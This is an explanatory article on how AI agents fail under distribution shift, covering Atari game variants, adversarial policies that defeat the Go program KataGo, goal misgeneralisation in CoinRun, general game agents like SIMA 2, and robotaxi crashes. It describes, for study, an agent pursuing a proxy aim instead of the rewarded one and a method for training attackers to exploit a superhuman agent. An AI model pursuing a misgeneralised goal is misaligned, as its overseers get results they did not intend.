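| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes between shots | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
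| Boxing: player's fighter turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Points are worth different amounts in different games, so Blüml and colleagues compared relative changes. They first subtracted what random play would score:

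> change = [(V − R_V) − (O − R_O)] / |O − R_O|

Here O is a player's score on the original game, V is the score on the variant, and R_O and R_V are the scores of random play on each. In Pong, PPO went from 38.6 points above random play on the original to 5.6 on the variant, a loss of 85%. IMPALA lost 10%. People went from 5.4 points above random play to 8.4, a gain of 55%, although they still lost to the computer.

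By this measure, people improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse at Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, and the other pixel-based agents generally lost more. In Ms. Pac-Man, every agent lost more than people did.

Some of the failures followed tiny changes. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314. Other failures suggest what the agents had learned. In Kangaroo, they tended to fight enemies instead of rescuing the joey, and they scored almost nothing when there were no enemies.

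An agent's success on one variant of a game is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. IMPALA did well in Freeway with the cars stopped, and PPO did badly. But in a second variant, with the cars stopped in different places, IMPALA scored only 11 and PPO scored 39.

The researchers also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of the raw screen. Some get a simplified picture with the background removed, and others get a list of objects with their positions and sizes. Colour changes hardly affected these agents. When the researchers recoloured the game River Raid, PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 368, but the score of an agent that received only object information went from 7,948 to 7,638. One type, SCoBots, makes its decisions with a branching set of explicit tests on the objects, and its score fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

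The object-based agents still did badly after most changes to the gameplay. In Frostbite, for example, the player has to jump between drifting ice floes. When the researchers lined up the floes and kept them still, no object-based agent scored more than 70, though the agents had scored between 265 and 2,821 on the original game. People's scores rose from 1,373 to 7,540. The agents had information about where the floes were, but they had evidently not learned a general method for jumping onto them.

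The human results come from a small sample. The study was completed by 160 people, and the analysis covers 128 of them after exclusions for inactivity and technical problems, though another passage in the paper mentions 134. Each person played only one game, so each average rests on eight or nine people, and a small gain such as the one in Breakout could be due to chance. Large gains can also be misleading. In the Asterix variant, people's scores rose from 1,358 to 20,384, but random play also scored nine times as much as before, so points were probably easier to earn. These caveats about the human scores don't explain why PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when its boxer changed colour.

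### An earlier test with Amidar

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found similar failures in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid. They built their own copy of the game so they could start it in states that never occur in normal play. In one test, they filled in a single line segment before the start. The agent earned only about a tenth of its usual reward, even though the change put it slightly closer to finishing the level.

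When the researchers filled in up to four segments or moved the starting position, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it. To test whether these versions were harder, they trained new agents on them instead of recruiting people. An agent trained with filled segments earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and one trained with random starting positions earned 90%, so both versions were quite playable. The check worked less well for versions with some enemies removed, where even an agent trained on the change earned only 14%.

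The original agent also consistently overestimated how much reward it would earn from the altered states, though its estimates were about right on the unaltered game.

### A superhuman Go program meets an unfamiliar opponent

These Atari agents could be fragile because they are fairly simple. That explanation is harder to apply to KataGo, the strongest freely available program for the board game Go. It plays far better than any human and searches thousands of possible continuations before choosing a move.

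In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned almost entirely by playing against itself, so it trained mainly on positions that arise between two copies of a strong player. An opponent with a different style can lead it into positions unlike those it trained on, even though the rules and the board are the same.

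Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find such positions. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

An early version of the attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon when it played without searching ahead. The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule about passing, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness.

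The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

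The attacker plays Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it, so its wins against KataGo come from a specific gap in KataGo's play, not from greater skill. The attacker also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without having trained against it.

People can copy the strategy. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Non-experts may be able to do this too, since a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a mid-level amateur who reported exploiting the same weakness.

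KataGo's defeats are a different kind of evidence from the Atari results, because Wang and colleagues searched for whatever would hurt the agent most, while Blüml and colleagues chose their changes without such a search. KataGo still beats people who play normally, but its defeats show that an agent can be superhuman on average and still play worse than a beginner in some positions.

### Attempts to fix KataGo

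In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with these rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after further training, it used a slightly different version of the same trick to win 47% of games against the improved KataGo, which was searching 4,096 positions per move.

In the same forum thread, the developer explained why the improvement was incomplete. KataGo had learned to recognise the danger shortly before the capture, but this knowledge had not yet spread back to earlier positions, where the capture could still be avoided.

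In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, which KataGo's developer had suggested might make large rings hard to recognise. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

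All of these defences failed against newly trained attackers:

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more ring positions in training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the institute FAR.AI, the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. One new attacker trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but 4% at 4,096.

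Most of the new attacks still used rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirmed that two attacks that had looked different also used them. The attacks varied in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these variations no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause of the weakness and suspected training by self-play. An agent that only plays itself may never meet an opponent that exposes its mistakes.

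Those tests end with the KataGo version from May 2024, so it is unclear whether current versions still have the ring weakness. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, has them play Go against a recent version of KataGo but does not check for this weakness.

### Is it fair to compare the agents with people?

An agent that has only played ordinary Pong has no evidence that following the opponent's paddle is a shortcut, because following it earned points just as following the ball would have. Likewise, an agent whose boxer was always the same colour had no reason to learn that a boxer could be red.

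People come to a game with a lifetime of other experience. They have seen balls bounce and cars park, and they know that someone who changes clothes is still the same person. The results from the object-based agents support this explanation. Their designers gave them some of that knowledge by telling them what the objects were, and most of the trouble with colour changes went away.

The study by Blüml and colleagues also gave people advantages that the agents did not have:

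- They read a description of the game. The sample page in the paper even tells players of Freeway that the cars have stopped.
- They played the variant last, after up to half an hour on the original, so some of their improvement may be practice.
- They could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variant, while the agents' networks stayed fixed.
- As beginners, they had room to improve. PPO could hardly have done better than 99 in Boxing, where 100 points is a knockout.

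Because of these differences, the comparison is not a fair contest between human learning and reinforcement learning. The paper's title suggests such a contest, although a footnote defines "intelligence" as the ability to adapt to simplified tasks like these. A fairer contest would need agents with experience of many other games, or people with no experience of the world.

The human scores are still a useful check on difficulty, because they show that most of the variants are playable, and often easier, for someone who understands the game. An agent that has learned to follow the paddle will fail when the paddle stops, and whether it had a fair chance to learn the right rule doesn't matter to anyone relying on it.

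A lack of outside experience also doesn't explain all the failures. IMPALA had also played only ordinary Pong, yet its performance barely dropped when the opponent froze. Moving the Space Invaders shields by one pixel cut DQN's score by two-thirds but slightly raised the score of a related agent, i-DQN. The design of the agent and its training therefore affect which rule it learns, even when the game is the same.

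KataGo is a stronger counterexample because after 2022 its training did include evidence of its mistake, so the objection that the agent never saw a relevant example doesn't apply. It learned to defend against the rings it had practised on, but new variations still defeated it. People already have a general idea of a ring to apply, so comparing KataGo with them isn't entirely fair either.

If narrow experience is much of the problem, more varied experience should help. Witty and colleagues found some evidence for this in Amidar. When they began each training game with 50 random moves, so that the agent took over from many different positions, it earned nearly twice as much reward in the altered versions. Training for longer on the usual game made it perform slightly worse in those versions.

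## Does training on many varied environments solve the problem?

Random opening moves, as in the Amidar experiment, are a simple way to vary an agent's training. Other researchers have generated thousands or even billions of environments for an agent to train in. Enough variation of the right sort can make a shortcut earn less reward than the rule it replaces.

The cow and camel pictures show how. There, the background rule was right 95% of the time in training and the shape rule 90%. Suppose the engineers give a share p of the pictures random backgrounds. The background rule is right on half of those, so its accuracy in training becomes

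> 0.95(1 − p) + 0.50p = 0.95 − 0.45p

This drops below 0.90 once p exceeds one ninth. If 12% of the pictures have random backgrounds, a learner that uses only the more accurate cue will use shape, even though the other 88% are unchanged.

### How many levels an agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure how much variety an agent needs in training. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a single coin at the far right, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could make as many as they wanted and hold some back for testing.

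They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels played each one more often. The table shows the percentage of levels completed by agents with two kinds of network, a small one of the type used in DQN and a larger one from IMPALA.

| Training levels | Small network: training levels → new levels | Larger network: training levels → new levels |
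|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 → 67 | 99 → 67 |
| 500 | 98 → 71 | 99 → 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 → 73 | 98 → 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 → 78 | 98 → 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 → 88 | 98 → 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 → 90 | 98 → 98 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks scored nearly perfectly on those levels but failed a third of new ones. The larger network almost closed the gap with 4,000 training levels, while the smaller one needed about 16,000. Other games required more levels. In a maze game, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap did not close completely until the agent was trained on 128,000.

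Sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one during training also helped. It raised the agent's score on new levels more than any of the standard techniques against memorisation that the researchers tried.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to the 16 games of the Procgen collection. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In a separate experiment, the researchers always presented the levels in the same order and started again from the first whenever the agent failed, roughly as in Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

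These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but they changed how researchers test game-playing agents. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition based on Procgen. The organisers believed it was the first competition to focus on generalisation across a broad set of generated tasks.

The test levels in these studies were new but came from the same distribution as the training levels. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was at the far right of every level.

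### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels and then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

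The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent's skills carry over to new conditions, but it uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. "Goal" here means only that the agent acts as if it were maximising some other reward, not that it wants anything.

To find out exactly what the agent had learned, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its rule was to keep moving right, not to reach the wall. Agents of this type also have a critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them, so the critic had learned a different shortcut from the one that guided the agent's movement.

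The problem would not have been clear from the agent's score alone. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a simple program that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.5%. So the agent probably collected most of its coins because they were in its way, not because it was aiming for them.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with randomly placed coins in a growing share of the levels. Random coins in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped further. It is surprising that so few were needed. If an agent that always runs right picks up 59% of moved coins by accident, it misses the other 41%, so it loses only about 0.8% of the available reward when 2% of levels have random coins. Training evidently favoured a different rule because this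 loss, though small, was consistent.

After this training, a moved coin is rare but no longer out-of-distribution. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others, reports a harder test. The agent was trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and then collected coins throughout the level, including in places where it had never seen one. So the training does not have to cover every possible position.

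Some shortcuts are more persistent. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a larger area around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

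Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a failure of capability. An incapable agent can cause accidents, but a capable one with the wrong aim can use its skills to cause much worse outcomes. The only harm in their games is a lower score, but the experiments show that an agent with general skill can perform well in varied conditions without having the intended aim. A test has to separate skill from aim to detect this.

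### An agent that learns by experimenting

The CoinRun agents had to apply a fixed rule to each new level. Varied training can also produce an agent that works out what to do by trial and error during testing, such as DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023).

AdA trained in XLand, a generator of three-dimensional worlds with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Each task combines a landscape, objects, a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. The generator often hides some of the rules, so the agent has to discover them.

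During training, AdA attempted each task up to six times in a row, for 10 to 40 seconds at a time. The world reset between attempts, but the agent kept its memory. An agent that tries out combinations of objects and remembers the results will earn more in later attempts than one that repeats its mistakes, so the training rewards experimenting and remembering. In testing, the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, and the agent adapts only through its memory.

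Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to learn much from, so the training software estimated which tasks gave AdA the most room to improve and concentrated on those. This worked much better than choosing tasks at random.

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On over 80% of them, its score improved with more attempts, and it kept improving with up to 13 attempts, more than it ever had in training. They also compared it with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. AdA's typical score rose with practice at least as steeply as people's. Comparing absolute scores is less reliable because the people reported lag in the controls.

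More variety helped here too. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, particularly on the tasks where scores were lowest.

### Incentives and practice

*Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024) makes a more general argument for this kind of training. Critics have long said that neural networks are bad at four things: combining familiar parts in new ways, learning a new task without forgetting the last one, learning from a few examples, and reasoning in several steps. Two of these critics, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, argued in 1988 that networks are a poor model of the mind because they lack the first of these abilities.

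Irie and Lake reply that researchers usually trained networks in ways that neither rewarded these abilities nor gave the networks a chance to practise them. For example, if a network learns to recognise animals and then letters, its training score in the second stage depends only on how well it recognises letters, so forgetting the animals doesn't lower the score.

Their remedy is to train a network on many small learning problems, called episodes. Each episode contains some demonstrations, a question and the right answer. To practise combining words, an episode might go like this:

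1. The demonstrations say that "skip" means A, "jump" means B and "jump twice" means B B.
2. The question asks what "skip twice" means.
3. The right answer is A A.

In the next episode "skip" might mean C, so memorising its meaning doesn't help. The network can do well across episodes only by reading the definitions and combining them. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network this way. It did well on two standard tests of this ability and combined made-up instructions much as people do. A network can also practise remembering if it learns two tasks in turn within an episode and is then tested on both. Kazuki Irie and colleagues used this method to overcome forgetting on a standard test where hand-designed methods had failed.

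Multi-step reasoning fits the scheme less well, because the training usually consists of worked solutions without separate demonstrations. Irie and Lake suggest that language models get much of their practice from ordinary text, which contains worked solutions and often introduces a new term before using it in new combinations.

If they are right, a network's failure at something it never practised is weak evidence that networks can't do it. But success after practice is also more limited than it looks, because a test episode may contain new words and still be the same type of episode as in training. Irie and Lake acknowledge that a network trained to break down one kind of problem probably can't break down very different ones. They also note that people usually have to design the episodes by hand.

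### Games outside the training set

New levels and new XLand tasks still come from a generator that the agent trained on. A different commercial game is a harder test, since the scenery, menus and rules may be new. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that attempts this. SIMA 2 is a version of the language model Gemini, fine-tuned on recordings of people playing and then trained by reinforcement learning. It trained on seven commercial games and three research environments. Like a human player, it sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse.

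The researchers tested it on two games they had kept out of this training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. It outscored its predecessor, SIMA 1, by over 10% in each. In Minecraft it completed 26 of 50 types of task, while SIMA 1 completed only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. People new to the games succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of tasks in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. These low figures show that the tasks were hard, but the people had learned the basics within two or three tasks.

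Minecraft was not entirely new to SIMA 2, because Gemini had learned about it from the internet. ASKA is a better test of generalisation because it came out only in June 2024.

Gemini's general knowledge was not enough by itself. Without game training, two versions of Gemini succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the environments that SIMA 2 trained on. SIMA 1 had plenty of practice at games but no general-purpose language model, and it did badly in the new games. This suggests that combining game training with a general-purpose language model matters, although SIMA 2 also differed from SIMA 1 in other ways.

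The game training also weakened other abilities. Compared with the original Gemini model, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower on a coding test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and nearly 20% lower on difficult science questions. *SIMA 2* describes this as a minor regression, which seems to understate the drop in science.

SIMA 2 also improved with further practice, without human demonstrations. In the game ASKA, one Gemini model suggested tasks and another scored the agent's attempts, and the researchers trained the agent on the results. At first the agent succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but eventually it succeeded at all of them. The same model scored the agent both in training and in the final test, so the agent may partly have learned what that model scores highly. But after a similar process with newly generated tasks, the agent also got much further in the game itself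 and built a shelter within an hour.

DeepMind had not announced a direct successor to SIMA 2 by August 2026, when *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented it as the company's general game-playing agent. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), however, reports that four agents based on the newer Gemini 4 Argon completed Minecraft that October, although they were not built for the game. Starting in a random world on the Easy setting, the agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their players, died 605 times and killed the final dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

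This is a far longer task than any in SIMA 2's tests, but the two results are hard to compare. The Argon agents acted through an existing code library for Minecraft, so they did not need to operate a keyboard and mouse as SIMA 2 does. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a model's results in games can depend heavily on its harness, the software that feeds it observations and carries out its actions. The run is strong evidence that a general model can plan, fix its mistakes and keep going for more than a day. It is weaker evidence that such a model can handle unfamiliar games, because so much has been written about Minecraft.

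### The designer still chooses what varies

The agent that ran past the coin had trained on 100,000 different levels. Another million of the same kind would not have helped, because the coin would have been on the right in all of them. A few thousand levels with the coin elsewhere made a large difference, but the researchers knew to include them only because they had already identified the problem.

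AdA's failures follow a similar pattern. It could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. Such situations are extremely rare among XLand's more than 10^40 tasks. Selecting tasks automatically does not remove the limit, since the system can only choose from what the generator produces. Google DeepMind (2021) acknowledged this about an earlier version of XLand, describing the learning process as limited only by the agent's network and the range of environments that XLand could express.

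Sometimes the training does not determine what the right behaviour is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered. A designer who wanted the agent to seek lines would have had to include lines of other colours in the training.

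Complete variation would have to include every local intervention in Richens and Everitt's sense, such as moving the coin while leaving the wall in place. No designer can list all of these for a real environment, and with robots even modest variety may take months of physical recording.

One response is to have another AI system supply the variety. DeepMind trained SIMA 2 in city scenes made by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds from a text description or a picture. The agent then did better on most test tasks in natural landscapes, which it had not trained on. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a newer generator that adds sound and more advanced physics. With such generators, nobody has to program each variation by hand. But people still decide which worlds to request and how to score the agent, and the tasks in the SIMA 2 experiment mostly involved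 finding the way to an object.

Another response is to search automatically for situations where the agent fails, then train on them. The attackers searched for KataGo's failures this way, but training on the examples they found did not fully remove its weakness.

DeepMind's next project may provide a more demanding test. Moufarek and Bolton describe plans to begin with an offline copy of the space game EVE Online and later move to EVE Frontier. Parts of EVE Frontier are programmable, so its rules can change, and an agent there would have to cope with changes its trainers did not choose.

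## How do driverless cars and robots handle what they were not trained for?

Roadworks, power cuts and people who ignore the rules can put a driverless car in situations it was not trained for, and it cannot start again after a mistake. The companies that run these cars therefore don't rely on generalisation alone. They restrict where the cars drive, program them to stop when something goes wrong, and employ people who can help remotely.

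### Operating areas, safe stops and remote staff

A car's operating area, or operational design domain, is the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions in which it may drive itself. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the operating area Uber set for its test cars in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's staff first drove each route by hand while sensors recorded the road markings, kerbs, signs and buildings. The self-driving software would start only on these mapped routes. Uber also limited the cars to 45 mph and kept them off highways and out of heavy rain and snow.

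Developers try to prevent distribution shift by limiting driverless cars to an operating area where conditions are close to those they prepared for. This works best for things a company can check in advance, such as whether a road is on the map, but the company can't control what other people on that road will do. Uber's cars had driven one 11.2-mile loop in Tempe about 50,000 times by March 2018, when one of them killed a pedestrian there.

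A car that can't safely continue should reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping or pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. The software also has to work out whether it is safe to stop or to move out of the way first, which depends on what is around the car.

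Remote staff are the other safeguard. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has "fleet response" agents who respond to its cars, according to a news report on LexisNexis. The cars sometimes send a request for confirmation before acting. This helps only if the software detects that it needs help and an agent is free to answer.

### Uber, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

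The woman who died in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not correctly predict her path.

The software used an object's label and tracking history to predict where the object would go. The label supplied a typical goal. For example, the software usually expected a vehicle to continue along its lane. The tracking history listed the places where the sensors had already detected the object. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using that history. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other", meaning unknown, and assumed that the object would stay where it was.

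The NTSB's timeline shows what happened when these rules met a person with a bicycle:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between the next lane and staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
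| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

She was crossing the road throughout. Her successive positions would have shown this whatever the label, but the software kept starting again without them.

The software also never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only while the label stayed the same. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

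Pedestrians were not rare on that road, so the situation was unusual only under the assumptions built into the software. A count three months later found 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on a stretch of about 500 feet, although a musical event nearby probably raised the number.

An earlier prediction would have left time to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. From 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, the stopping distance at that rate is

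> 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

The car would have needed some extra distance for the brakes to reach full force, but 3.9 seconds before impact it was still about 74 metres away.

Uber's software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. By then, braking within the software's limits could not prevent the crash. The software then did nothing for a second, because Uber had added a delay to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

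The car, a Volvo, also had a much simpler factory-fitted emergency braking system that might have saved the pedestrian's life, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

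Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid a collision. It also made Volvo's braking system available during self-driving, put a second operator in each car and began monitoring the operators' attention. The city of Tempe replaced the median's decorative brickwork, which looked like a footpath, with rocks.

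### Cruise, 2023: a collision misread as a side impact

Cruise was a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

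Koopman reconstructed the crash from investigations that Cruise commissioned. The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently. The Cruise car finally braked in response to an unidentified obstacle, not to a person it was tracking.

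The next error came after the impact. One software component selected the car's response to a collision, partly from where the object had struck the car. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a notice Cruise filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, this component misclassified the collision as a side impact. It therefore directed the car to pull over instead of staying where it was. The car began to move about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

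A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Like Dennett's first robot, which knew that the bomb was on the wagon, the car did not use information it had about what would move with it. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

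Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the software should have waited for them. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly because people had criticised earlier ones for blocking traffic.

Cruise's staff said that expecting software to track a pedestrian through such a crash was "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The sequence was rare, but a driver doesn't need to have experienced it to infer that someone who has just disappeared in front of a car may be underneath it. The technical investigators Cruise commissioned accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

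California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. The regulator accused the company of not disclosing the dragging, and the investigation that Cruise (2024) released confirmed that its staff had not pointed it out in their first meetings with officials. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and updated the component that chooses a response after a collision. It reported that an updated car would have stayed still in the same situation. The recall notice mentions no change to how the software tracks people who disappear from view.

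### Waymo, December 2025: too many questions at once

The Cruise car moved without waiting for advice, but two years later Waymo's cars caused trouble in San Francisco by waiting too long. On 20 December 2025, a power cut that affected 130,000 customers at one point darkened traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

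The software could already handle a single dark traffic light. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat one as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

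A small calculation shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 40. Each car gets an answer almost immediately. If a power cut raises the number to 100 a minute, 40 more requests go unanswered each minute. After a quarter of an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes. (These figures are invented.)

The new element was the number of traffic lights that were dark at the same time. Testing one car at one dark junction could not have revealed the problem, because it came from many cars needing help at once. The cars also got in each other's way. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, noted that staff might have to free particular cars before others could move. That is hard to do if the system treats each car separately.

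The cars had no information that a large area of the city had lost power, though most people there knew. Someone who knows about a power cut can explain the next unlit traffic light and has less reason to ask about it. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so they could cross unlit junctions more decisively. It also revised its emergency procedures and its rules for confirmation requests.

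### Waymo, 2026: closed lanes on freeways

In 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Freeways have no crosswalks and few junctions, but mistakes there happen at high speed. Closed lanes soon caused repeated problems.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

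Waymo said these errors may have happened because the software failed to recognise a construction zone or because it put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, the software could have detected the cones correctly and still made the wrong decision, so better recognition alone would not fix the problem.

An update in June addressed both possibilities. It helped the cars recognise construction zones, gave those zones a higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the update by 29 June, and freeway trips resumed.

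The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

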